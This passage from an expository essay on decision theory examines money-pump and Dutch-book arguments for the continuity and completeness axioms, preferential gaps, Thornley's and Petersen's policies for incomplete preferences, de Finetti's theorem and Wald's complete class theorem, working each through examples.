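Continuity rules out a different kind of caution. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to death, but also prefer one bar to any gamble between two bars and death, however small the risk of death. No utility function can represent these preferences.

Suppose that they would pay $1 for the second bar. They then prefer two bars for $1 to one free bar, and one free bar to two free bars with any risk of death. By transitivity, they prefer two safe bars for $1 to two free bars with any risk of death, however small. If they start with two bars and a one-in-a-billion risk, they will pay a trader $1 to remove the risk. They will pay the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk.

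For comparison, suppose an expected-utility maximiser values each extra dollar about equally over this range and would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk. The payment would fall towards zero with the risk, to about a cent for a one-in-a-billion risk and a thousandth of a cent for a one-in-a-trillion risk.

*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this "almost a money-pump argument", because the agent does get something for the $1. Two bars minus $1 are not a souring of the risky pair, which includes a possible death. But the agent is extremely likely to end up with what they would have had anyway, minus $1, and the trader can make this as likely as they wish by choosing a smaller risk.

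In the opposite violation, someone will pay for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently wonderful outcome. They might pay $1 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of immortality, and another $1 for an even smaller chance. The trader receives a fixed payment, with an arbitrarily small chance of having to provide anything in return.

Gustafsson therefore adds the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, a rational agent does not give up a fixed amount of something they care about if they are arbitrarily likely to end up with what they would have had by refusing every offer, minus that amount. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one against paying for nothing, but still finds it compelling.

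The argument for continuity is safer than the one for independence in one respect, because the agent makes only one choice. It therefore uses neither backward induction nor separability, and the agent can't escape the pump through resolute choice. But the argument assumes completeness, transitivity and the strong version of independence, so any weakness in the arguments for those axioms weakens it too. Hammond has to add continuity as a separate axiom, which he calls minor but necessary.

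### Should the limit principle persuade someone with absolute priorities?

Someone who puts survival before everything else has little reason to accept the limit principle. They believe that removing even a tiny risk of death is worth more than $1, while the principle implies that it is irrational to keep paying $1 as the risk gets smaller. By contrast, the gambler who pays $1,000 for their own ticket gets nothing, even by their own standards, that they could not have had for free.

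No single payment reveals the fault either, because each choice, as with the rescue service, is consistent with some finite value of a life. Only the whole pattern conflicts with expected utility. By contrast, the independence pump needs just one decision tree to show that the person pays and gets nothing in return.

A trader could still make money from such people by creating tiny risks and charging to remove them. This looks more like exploitation, because the victim would have been safe if the trader had stayed away. But an expected-utility maximiser will also pay to escape a threat if it is serious enough. A much smaller threat can extract payment from someone with an absolute priority, so they have a practical reason to protect themselves from such traders.

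Gustafsson replies to people who claim an infinite difference in value that they should then be willing to pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, which seems fanatical. Yet he concedes that infinite differences in preference might justify such behaviour. He concludes that the argument for continuity is compelling if the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference. This condition excludes the agents who most clearly violate continuity, including the rescue service that puts lives before money.

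Everyday behaviour is a better reason to doubt that many people have such priorities. Eating a candy bar carries some risk of choking, and walking to the shop some risk of a fatal accident. Someone who would accept no additional risk of death for a second bar could not cross the road to get one. Most people who say that no pleasure is worth any risk of death take such risks every day, so their preferences may satisfy continuity. But this is evidence about what people prefer. Someone who did stay at home, and accepted going without, would not be paying for anything they could have kept for free.

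## Completeness: can an agent with gaps in its preferences be exploited?

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the strong version of independence and continuity all assume that the agent can rank any two options. Many people would say they can't always do this. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) describes Patricia, who is choosing between life as an artist, with creative freedom and no employer, and life as a banker, with financial stability and regular travel. Neither life seems better for her overall, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because another $1,000 in salary wouldn't decide the matter.

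### The small-improvement test

A small raise can distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Let A be the artist's life, B the banker's life, and A⁺ the artist's life with another $1,000 in salary. Patricia prefers A⁺ to A, but she has no preference between A and B, or between A⁺ and B. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A⁺ to B. She doesn't, so she has a preferential gap between A and B rather than being indifferent.

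This test relies on transitivity. The tea drinker who can't taste a difference of one gram of sugar gives the same pattern of answers, preferring 10 grams to 12 but having no preference between 11 grams and either of the others. They may be indifferent in both cases, which would violate transitivity rather than completeness. The pattern therefore rules out a utility function by showing that completeness or transitivity fails, but it doesn't show which.

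*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that this is one of three similar arguments for the same conclusion, and derives the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. According to the paper, the arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete. Patricia's case suggests why. If her preferences have gaps, she can avoid A and choose either A⁺ or B, since she prefers no available option to either. If her preferences were complete, the same answers would make her indifference intransitive, like the tea drinker's. These arguments involve no series of choices, so they don't show that anyone can exploit Patricia.

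A gap is also different from not having thought about the options. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. Completeness therefore requires only that Patricia could rank the two lives if she compared them. She has a gap if she compares them and still can't rank them.

### Is it enough that she must choose?

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people have often defended completeness by claiming that "people, in the end, make choices". Poole and Mackworth similarly defend it by arguing that whatever an agent does amounts to a preference. Patricia will end up with some career, but if she takes A, this shows at most that she doesn't prefer B. She could have taken A because she preferred it, was indifferent, or had a gap in her preferences and had to pick something.

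A longer series of choices can reveal a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose Patricia prefers A⁺ to A. She chooses A over B, then exchanges A for B, and then refuses to exchange B for A⁺. If her preferences are stable and guide her choices, the first two choices show that she prefers neither A nor B to the other. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer A⁺ to B and accept the last exchange, so her refusal reveals a gap. An observer can conclude this only if they already know that she prefers A⁺ to A and that her indifference would be transitive.

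According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, Savage recognised how hard it is to distinguish gaps from indifference, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete, because Patricia can't both prefer A to B and prefer B to A. But it isn't transitive when her preferences have gaps, because A⁺ is not preferred to B and B is not preferred to A, yet A⁺ is preferred to A. Her preferences therefore still can't be represented by a utility function.

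The paper says that Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler reject the view that rationality requires completeness. It also argues that a theory of people's tastes should allow for indecision, since we recognise it in ourselves and others. A defender of completeness therefore needs to show that something is wrong with having gaps in one's preferences, and a money pump might show this.

### A pump that permits a loss

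The simplest pump against gaps comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang in 1997. Suppose Patricia has a funded place as an artist, A, and a broker can exchange it for a job at a bank, B. Let A⁻ be the artist's place minus $1,000. Patricia prefers A to A⁻, but has a gap between B and each of them. The broker announces two offers:

1. She can exchange A for B.
2. If she accepts, she can exchange B for A⁻.

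She doesn't prefer A to B, so she might accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so she might accept the second. She would then have paid $1,000 for a place she could have kept for free.

But her preferences don't require either exchange. She can keep A, or accept B and stop there. If she stops at B, the broker has only exchanged one contract for another, which may not be profitable. The pump can therefore lead to a loss, but it isn't a forcing money pump, in which rationality requires the agent to take every step towards the loss.

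Hammond described a related pump in which Patricia first chooses between two paths. One leads to a choice between A⁻ and B, and the other to a choice between A and B⁻ (the bank job minus $1,000). Whichever path she takes, she may pick a worse version of something she could have had on the other, but again nothing forces her to.

### The precaution rule

To build a forcing pump, Gustafsson first argues that Patricia should refuse Chang's opening offer. If she accepts, she could end up with A⁻, which is worse than A, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to A. He defends, roughly, the rule that an agent shouldn't give up X for a later choice between a soured X and Y unless she prefers Y to the soured X.

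His more careful argument for this rule has four steps:

- Accepting both of Chang's offers is irrational as a sequence, because it leaves Patricia with a soured version of what she gave up.
- If her beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the choices in an irrational sequence must be irrational.
- By decision-tree separability, the second choice is not irrational. A is no longer available, and she has no preference between A⁻ and B. So the first choice must be the irrational one.
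- Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So accepting the first offer is irrational even if she will go on to keep B.

Rabinowicz disputes the second step. Suppose Patricia is undecided between two complete rankings. The first, from best to worst, is B, A, A⁻, which supports exchanging A for B. The second is A, A⁻, B, which supports exchanging B for A⁻. Neither ranking supports both exchanges, so the sequence is irrational although each choice seems acceptable.

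Gustafsson replies that this example requires the agent to ignore the second offer when she considers the first. Rabinowicz suggests that she might instead be wrongly confident that she will keep B. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the sequence would then be useless, because it would never steer her away from completing the sequence.

### A pump that forces the loss

The Precaution Money Pump uses this rule twice. Let A⁻⁻ be the artist's place minus $2,000. Patricia has a gap between every version of the artist's place and every version of the bank job that the broker will offer. She starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the process:

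1. She can pay $1,000 to keep the artist's place, which gives her A⁻.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2,000 to keep it, which gives her A⁻⁻.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for B.
4. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for B⁻.

Refusing all four offers leaves her with A for free. The table works backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
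|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B⁻ | A | Either, because she has a gap |
| 3 | B | A or B⁻ | Accepts, by the precaution rule |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | B | Either, because she has a gap |
| 1 | A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | Accepts, by the precaution rule |

At the third offer, refusing could leave her with B⁻, a worse version of the B she can have now, and she doesn't prefer A to B⁻. At the first offer, refusing could leave her with A⁻⁻, a worse version of A⁻, and she doesn't prefer B to A⁻⁻. So she pays $1,000 at the start.

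As in the upfront pump against cycles, we need not assume that Patricia would stay rational after a mistake. If she could reach all four offers without a mistake, the precaution rule would make it a mistake to refuse the third, so she could not reach the fourth without one after all. If she could reach only the first three without a mistake, she would accept the third, so refusing the first would risk A⁻⁻ and would be a mistake. If she could reach only the first two, refusing the second would be a mistake, so she would pay $2,000 there, and it would be better to pay $1,000 at once. In every case, refusing the first offer is a mistake.

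If the gaps remain when the payments are larger, the broker can add earlier rounds with higher prices and make the agent's loss as large as the gaps allow.

| Premise | Needed for the precaution rule? |
|---|---|
| A sequence that leaves the agent with a soured version of what it gave up is irrational | Yes |
| An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order | Yes |
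| Decision-tree separability | Yes |
| What the agent will in fact do later does not affect whether a choice is rational now | Yes |
| A gap survives some souring of at least one option | No |
| If a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other | No |
| The agent uses backward induction at points it can reach without a mistake | No |
| Knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational | No |
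| The series of offers is possible | No |
| Preferences that would force irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all | No |

The argument depends mainly on the first four premises, because without the precaution rule the agent is permitted to take the loss but not forced to. Gustafsson stipulates that gaps survive some souring, but it is a further assumption, the symmetry premise, that they do so whichever option is soured. Symmetry may fail if one option is never existing, which seems to have no soured version, but Gustafsson excludes such options as irrelevant to the choices an agent could face.

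The precaution rule is less attractive than it first seems. Suppose two utility functions represent Patricia's preferences, so that she prefers one option to another only if both functions rank the first higher.

| | A | B | B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second function | 5 | 10 | 9 |

If she is equally likely to choose A or B⁻ after refusing the third offer, refusing has an expected utility of 7 on both functions. B has a utility of 5 on the first and 10 on the second. She therefore has a preference gap between accepting B and refusing it, yet the rule requires her to accept. If she were indifferent between A and B, the risk of ending up with B⁻ would be a good reason to take B now. Because she has a gap instead, a small disadvantage to one option need not determine her choice.

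### Thornley's policy

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences adopt a policy of never choosing an option they strictly disprefer to one they have already turned down. If Patricia accepts B in Chang's pump, she has turned down A, so she won't later accept A⁻. In the Precaution Money Pump, once she has refused to pay $1,000, she won't pay $2,000. If she refuses B, she won't later accept B⁻. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

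A resolute Mr S. has to refuse something he prefers. Thornley argues that the policy never requires this, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which offers are coming.
- The agent can use backward induction.

Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it preferred X to both Y and Z, it would foresee that going on leads to something worse, and it would take X. So if it goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X by its own preferences.

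Suppose the policy required the agent to choose against a preference. The agent would have to reject Y because it prefers X to Y, and choose Z even though it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it would prefer X to Z. But then both Y and Z would be worse than X, so the agent would not have gone on. This contradiction completes the proof.

The same reasoning applies to longer series. If the policy rules out an option because the agent has turned down something better, then by transitivity it also rules out anything worse than that option. So an option the policy allows is never worse than one it rules out. When several allowed options remain, the agent can choose one that is not worse than any of the others.

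To be sure of being able to follow the policy, an agent must know which offers are coming. Suppose Patricia exchanges A for B, and the bank then unexpectedly closes, leaving her with a choice between A⁻ and A⁻⁻. The policy forbids both, so she can't comply, but her loss comes from missing information, not from the gap in her preferences.

### Are the earlier options sunk costs?

Thornley's policy resembles the mildest form of resolute choice, which Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. An agent who chooses this way keeps to a plan unless they prefer to leave it. Gustafsson accepts that this would block the argument for the precaution rule if rationality required it, but he finds no reason to think that departing from the plan would be irrational.

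Suppose Patricia plans to keep A and reaches the broker's fourth offer. Her only reason to rule out B⁻ at the start was that she could have had B instead. She can no longer have B, and she doesn't prefer A to B⁻. Gustafsson concludes that the missed chance to take B is a sunk cost, so it can't make accepting B⁻ irrational now.

This is a good reply to the claim that breaking the policy is irrational at that moment, but it doesn't show that following the policy is irrational. In the usual sunk-cost case, people accept something worse because of what they have already spent. Patricia accepts nothing worse by keeping A. She has to pick between two options she can't rank, and the policy lets her do so while avoiding dominated plans. Even under separability, she is free to pick A. Rabinowicz stressed that an agent can rationally *expect* to keep to its plans, which is a weaker claim than that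 it must.

Gustafsson's remaining objection is that refusing to pay at the first offer is irrational even if Patricia is certain that she will follow a safe tie-breaking rule later, because the argument for the precaution rule does not depend on what she expects to do. She must then pay $1,000 to avoid the risk of a choice that she knows she won't make. Someone who finds that implausible has a reason to reject one of the four steps. Whatever rationality requires, an agent that reliably follows such a rule does not lose the money.

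### Adding chance events

Thornley's proof deals with options the agent has turned down, but a chance event can create losses before the agent has turned down anything. Suppose a coin toss gives Patricia A on heads and B on tails. After heads, the broker will offer B⁻ for A, and after tails, A⁻ for B. She has a gap in both cases, so she might accept either exchange. But if she would accept both, she has an even chance of A⁻ or B⁻ instead of an even chance of A or B. Her chances of each career are the same, but she is certain to be $1,000 poorer.

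The policy doesn't prevent this if she applies it only to options she has already refused, because after heads she has turned down nothing better than B⁻. She needs to compare whole plans, including what she would have done after tails.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), written to defend a design for AI systems that rely on preferential gaps, gives a formal rule that does this. It builds on Richard Bradley's rule of strong maximality, under which the agent first eliminates every option that it ranks below another, and then any remaining option that it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this rule to the plans available at each point and adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent chooses one that was not strictly dominated earlier.

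Before the toss, Patricia rules out accepting both exchanges, because that plan is worse than refusing both. She may plan to accept after heads and refuse after tails, since an even chance of B⁻ or B is not worse than an even chance of A or B. She may also plan the reverse. After the toss, she has to remember which plan she chose, so her choice after heads depends on what she would have done after tails. This dependence is harder to reconcile with separability than remembering a rejected offer is, but it never requires her to choose against a preference.

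Petersen proves results for several ways of making decisions over time. The agent's preferences must satisfy strong acyclicity, which also rules out the preferences of Mr S. and the tea drinker, but they need not be fully transitive. Without chance events, an agent's strict preferences can't force it into a loss, even if it considers only one choice at a time. To avoid losses that its preferences merely permit, the agent must plan ahead with the dynamic rule.

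With chance events, an agent that repeatedly picks an acceptable plan is safe if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction is safe even without this restriction. When several later choices are acceptable, it considers each possibility separately and compares the resulting plans. Petersen shows that the dynamic rule is enough to protect this agent, but strong maximality alone is not.

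These results don't contradict Gustafsson's claim to have found a forcing pump. Petersen calls a pump forcing only if the agent's preferences compel each step, and Patricia's never compel her to pay the broker. Gustafsson's pump is forcing because he also treats the precaution rule as a requirement of rationality.

### Does the policy complete the agent's preferences?

After exchanging A for B, Patricia will refuse A⁻, just as she would if she preferred B to A⁻. As she turns down more options, she will more often choose as if she had a preference between options she can't rank. Under Thornley's policy, she behaves as though her preferences have no gaps once she has turned down, for each pair of options she can't rank, something she prefers to one of them. This may take a very long time or never happen.

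Gustafsson could welcome such a change. If an agent has to close its preference gaps to avoid a pump, he counts that as evidence against the gaps, just as he counts it against Mr S.'s cyclic preferences that Mr S. escapes by giving them up. So it matters whether Patricia has closed a gap or only settled on an option.

Petersen argues that when an agent knows its decision tree, it has only settled on an option. He distinguishes what the agent may choose from what it does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily and starts walking. We can now predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have picked the other at the start.

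This argument doesn't apply if the agent meets possibilities it had never considered, so Petersen treats that case separately. For trees without chance events, the results show that no completion occurs if no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of options that the agent can't rank against each other permanently limits how much completion can occur. There are always some sets of options for which the agent never completes its preferences.

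A reader's comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this redefines the problem. If an agent picks a plan for the whole tree at the start and sticks to it, all the completing of its preferences happens in the first step. This is a fair point for someone predicting the agent after that step, since the plan fixes choices that the gaps would otherwise leave open. But the theorem is about preferences over all lotteries, and choosing one plan doesn't rank all the others.

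The chosen plan also doesn't have to match what an expected-utility maximiser with the same strict preferences would choose. Suppose Patricia can combine the two careers part-time, which scores 6 on both of her utility functions. A scores 10 and 5, and B scores 5 and 10, so she has a gap between the part-time option and each full-time career, and she may choose the part-time option from the three. But she prefers an even chance of A or B, which scores 7.5 on both functions, to the part-time option. An expected-utility maximiser with this preference must assign A or B a higher utility than the part-time option, because the average of two numbers can't be higher than both. It therefore wouldn't choose the part-time option from the three.

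### An argument from a single choice

Tarsney and colleagues argue against gaps without using offers or exchanges. Their argument is about which outcomes are better, for individuals and overall, and not directly about an agent's preferences. It involves two people and one coin. Let a be an artist's life and b a banker's life, and suppose the two are incomparable in value. Let a⁺ be a slightly better artist's life than a that is still incomparable with b.

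| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery, Patricia | a | b |
| First lottery, other person | b | a |
| Second lottery, Patricia | a⁺ | b |
| Second lottery, other person | a⁺ | b |

Each person has an even chance of a or b in the first lottery and an even chance of a⁺ or b in the second, so the second is better for both of them. It is also better overall, by a principle the paper calls Personal Good.

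In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, however the coin lands. In the second, both become artists or both become bankers. If a and b are incomparable, no result of either lottery seems better than any result of the other, because the small improvement from a to a⁺ isn't enough to decide the comparison. According to a principle called Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if one of its possible results is better than some possible result of the other. So the second lottery is not better. The two principles therefore conflict if a and b are incomparable, and anyone who accepts both must deny that they are.

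Thornley's policy doesn't help here, because there is only one choice, so no option has been turned down earlier. A defender of incomparability has to reject one of the principles. Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response, especially for those who regard incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. If each ranking adds up the two people's utilities, for instance, they all place the second lottery higher, because it replaces a with a⁺ and leaves the chances unchanged. But the rankings differ on which individual results are better. Patricia's preference for a coin toss over the part-time option violates a similar principle for preferences.

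Some philosophers who believe in gaps cannot give this response, because they accept a stronger principle that compares the results in each state of the world separately. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two envelopes contains A and which contains B, and someone adds $1,000 to the right-hand envelope. That envelope now offers the same chances of each career with more money, so by stochastic dominance it is better. But Patricia knows that, however the coin landed, she has a gap between the contents of the two envelopes, so the stronger principle implies that the right-hand envelope is not better. Negative Dominance avoids this conflict with stochastic dominance, because each envelope might contain A, and A with $1,000 is better than A alone. The stronger principle entails Negative Dominance, so anyone who accepts it must give up either Personal Good or incomparability.

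### Why the other axioms depend on this one

Besides ruling out a utility function, a gap weakens the case for the remaining axioms.

Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, considers someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law. He argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and can be indeterminate. If the person's preferences are indeterminate, they have a complete ranking, but there is no definite fact about which ranking it is.

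Suppose Patricia prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between an even chance of A or B and an even chance of A⁻ or B. The strong version of independence requires her to prefer the first, so her gap violates it. But she hasn't reversed a preference, so the basic pump doesn't apply. Gustafsson's method of souring one mixture to produce a reversal may not work either, because the gap can remain after the souring.

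A gap in preferences can also violate continuity. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to death, but never prefer a gamble between two bars and death to one bar. Continuity requires them to prefer some such gamble. They prefer the single bar when the risk of death is large, but when it is small they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent between them. Gustafsson's argument requires them to prefer one bar to a gamble with even the smallest risk of death, so that they will always pay a fixed amount to remove the risk. Because they have a gap when the risk is small, they can keep their money and accept it.

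## Theorems that do mention sure loss or domination

Unlike the VNM theorem, some theorems include sure loss or domination in their statements. The three best known are about betting odds, statistical decisions and shopping. Writers often cite the first two alongside the VNM theorem to support the stronger claim. All three rely on assumptions that limit what they prove about preferences.

### De Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book

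Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person loses 20 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the person instead values each ticket at 40 cents, the bookmaker buys both from them for 80 cents and collects $1. The person can avoid a guaranteed loss only if their prices for the two tickets add up to $1.

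The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the theory. *Decision Theories for Some IPs* (Seidenfeld 2007) states de Finetti's theorem in a general form. An agent names a price for each uncertain payment in a collection. It must be willing to buy or sell small amounts of each payment at that price, and to accept any finite combination of such deals. The prices are incoherent if some combination loses at least a fixed amount in every possible state of the world, and otherwise they are coherent.

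> The prices are coherent if and only if some probability distribution over the states makes every price the expected value of its payment.

Half of the proof is short. If every price is an expected value, each deal has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite combination of deals. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, so none exists.

The other half shows that there is a Dutch book whenever the prices don't fit any probabilities. For example, suppose the person prices a ticket on light rain at 30 cents, one on heavy rain at 20 cents and one on any rain at 40 cents. The bookmaker sells the person the first two for 50 cents and buys the third for 40. If it rains, the person collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another, and if it stays dry, no ticket pays, so the person loses 10 cents either way.

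This theorem does concern sure loss, but it constrains the agent's betting prices, and through them its degrees of belief. Mr S. could give coherent odds on the weather and still have cyclic preferences among job contracts.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has a single price at which it will either buy or sell. Suppose someone thinks only that the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 per cent. They will buy either ticket for up to 40 cents and sell it for 60 cents or more. They therefore pay at most 80 cents for the pair and sell it for at least $1.20. The bookmaker can't make a book against them with these tickets, even though no single probability determines their prices.

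Seidenfeld describes three rules for people who use a set of probabilities like this, all of which avoid sure loss:

- Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value, across all the probabilities in the set, is highest. It ranks all options but violates independence.
- Maximality rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. It does not produce a complete ranking.
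- E-admissibility allows an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. It does not produce a complete ranking either.

All three agree with expected utility when the set contains only one probability. De Finetti excludes these agents by assuming a single price for buying and selling, much as the VNM theorem excludes gaps in preferences by assuming completeness.

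These rules avoid a sure loss when the agent judges all the bets together, but they can lead the agent to reverse a preference over a series of choices. Suppose a Γ-maximin agent thinks the chance of rain is between 25 and 75 per cent. A fair coin will determine whether they get a $1 ticket on rain or one on no rain. Before the toss, the arrangement gives them an even chance of $1 whatever the weather, which they prefer to a sure 40 cents. After the toss, the lowest expected value of whichever ticket they hold is 25 cents, so they prefer the 40 cents. De Finetti's theorem covers only bets that the agent considers together, so it does not apply to this reversal.

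### From degrees of belief to losses

Another assumption is that the value of several bets is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets for a chance to win enough for a magazine, but refuse to make both because he might then have to walk home. A bookmaker whose scheme requires both bets can't use it on him.

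We could avoid this problem by making the bets pay out in utility instead of money. But we would then have to assume that the man has numerical utilities that we can add, so the argument couldn't establish that he has them. In its version of the argument, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assumes that utility equals monetary payoff.

Pettigrew (2018) discusses a related objection from Brian Hedden in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. Under the Dutch book argument, someone who is 60 per cent confident of rain should pay 60 cents for the ticket. Hedden objects that expected utility determines what they should pay, and that it often gives a different price.

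Someone with incoherent prices may never lose anything, because they can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookmaker. A bookmaker could also take the other side by mistake. If the person who prices both tickets at 60 cents sells the pair, they are sure to gain 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and points out that we could use it in a parallel argument *for* violating the laws of probability. His solution is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Then someone with coherent prices can also make a sure gain if a bookmaker offers them tickets cheaply enough, but only incoherent prices lead people to accept a sure loss.

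*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides arguments of this kind into three premises, of which only the second is a theorem. In the rain ticket example, the other two are assumptions that the person's degrees of belief make the bets acceptable and that accepting a sure loss is a sign of irrationality. The Stanford entry concludes that the argument shows a defect in how incoherent agents evaluate their options, given idealising assumptions about how beliefs are connected to evaluations of bets.

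### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald studied decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. Suppose someone must decide whether to take an umbrella after hearing a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, in wet and dry weather alike. Getting wet is a loss of 10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 2, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. They could also wear a poncho, which is a loss of 1.5 in any weather.

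| Rule | Average loss if it rains | Average loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 2 |
| Follow the forecast | 2 | 0.4 |
| Never take the umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 8 | 1.6 |
| Always take the poncho | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite, because its average loss is lower in both kinds of weather. No other single rule in the table dominates the poncho, but tossing a coin to choose between always taking the umbrella and following the forecast does. The average loss is then 1 in rain and 1.2 in dry weather, lower than the poncho's in both.

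Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered all the rules that minimise average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. These are called Bayes rules. Roughly, he showed that under weak conditions we never need to look outside this class, because for any other rule it contains one that does at least as well in every state. For finitely many states and finite losses, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, prove two results:

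- If a rule minimises average loss under probabilities that are all above zero, no other rule dominates it.
- If no other rule dominates a rule, it minimises average loss under some probabilities, although some of these may be zero.

In the example, following the forecast is best if the chance of rain is between 1/21 and 4/9. Always taking the umbrella is best above that range, and never taking it is best below. Neither doing the opposite of the forecast nor taking the poncho is best at any probability.

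The first result holds because a rule that does better than another in one state and no worse in the others has a lower average loss whenever every state has a probability above zero.

For the second, we can plot each rule as a point, with its loss in rain on the horizontal axis and in dry weather on the vertical. Choosing between two rules at random gives the points on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a region with no dents. If no rule dominates a given rule, no achievable point is lower on one axis without being higher on the other. We can therefore draw a line through that rule's point with the whole region on or above it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

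These probabilities can be zero because the line may be horizontal or vertical. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), an online essay defending this approach to decision theory, originally overlooked this possibility. A reader gave a counterexample similar to this one. Suppose you have to state a probability p that a coin will land heads, and your loss is (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Answering 0 is undominated, because every other answer has a greater loss on tails. But if you assign any positive probability to heads, your best answer is that probability, so answering 0 is best only if you are certain of tails.

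More complicated problems can also break the link between undominated rules and Bayes rules. Without strong assumptions about compactness and continuity, some undominated rules are not best under any ordinary probabilities, according to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* by Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021). They restore the link by allowing probabilities that are infinitely small but above zero.

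*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) uses a similar result to determine which actions an observer can explain. An action is not best under any beliefs if and only if some mixture of other actions is strictly better in every state. Seidenfeld attributes a result of this kind to the game theorist David Pearce's 1984 work and notes that it takes the utilities of outcomes as given.

### Where do the losses come from?

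The complete class theorem comes closer to the stronger claim than de Finetti's does, because it connects avoiding domination with minimising an expected loss. But it takes numerical losses as given, so it assumes that preferences over the results within each state are complete and transitive. If someone can't say whether they would rather have an umbrella or a poncho in the rain, no single set of numbers represents their losses in that state, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

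The table also uses averages. The loss of 2 for following the forecast in rain is a 20 per cent chance of getting wet multiplied by a loss of 10. Someone with the attitude to risk Buchak describes might weight that chance differently, and would reject the average as a summary of the rule. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent already treats known chances as expected utility requires, and adds only the probabilities of the states.

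The essay *Complete Class* tries to weaken these assumptions. It suggests applying the VNM theorem to preferences within each state to get numerical losses, but this requires the VNM axioms. It then sketches how to remove independence and continuity, leaving completeness and transitivity. Avoiding domination is supposed to imply independence if we treat the coin tosses in a random choice as part of the state of the world, and we can do without continuity if we allow infinite utilities. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a 2026 post that proposes a different theorem, also objects that the complete class theorem starts by assuming a utility function.

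Despite this limitation, abramdemski prefers the theorem to money pumps and Dutch books because it does not depend on hypothetical trades. An adviser could use it to point someone to a better rule that is already available. For example, someone who accepts the losses in the umbrella table has a reason to leave the poncho at home even if no one ever offers them a trade.

But someone can avoid dominated rules without having the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, finds that someone who follows Wald's approach may have other preferences and still always choose as if they maximised expected utility. This holds even for Wald's minimax rule, which minimises the worst average loss.

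In the umbrella example, a person using minimax would follow the forecast with probability 5/9 and otherwise take the umbrella. Their average loss would be about 1.11 in either weather. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the chance of rain was 4/9 could do the same, because the two rules would be equally good. But the minimax user prefers the poncho to either rule alone, because its worst loss is 1.5 rather than 2, and prefers the mixture of the two rules to the poncho. No expected-utility maximiser could have both preferences, because a mixture of two rules never has a lower expected loss than the better of the two.

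The difference affects their choices if they can't randomise. They would then take the poncho, which no expected-utility maximiser with these losses would do. The theorem doesn't rule out that choice, because none of the remaining rules dominates the poncho.

### Money pumps in shopping data

Economists have proved a theorem that being free of money pumps is equivalent to having a utility function of a certain kind. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) presents it with a simple example, given here with apples and pears as the two goods.

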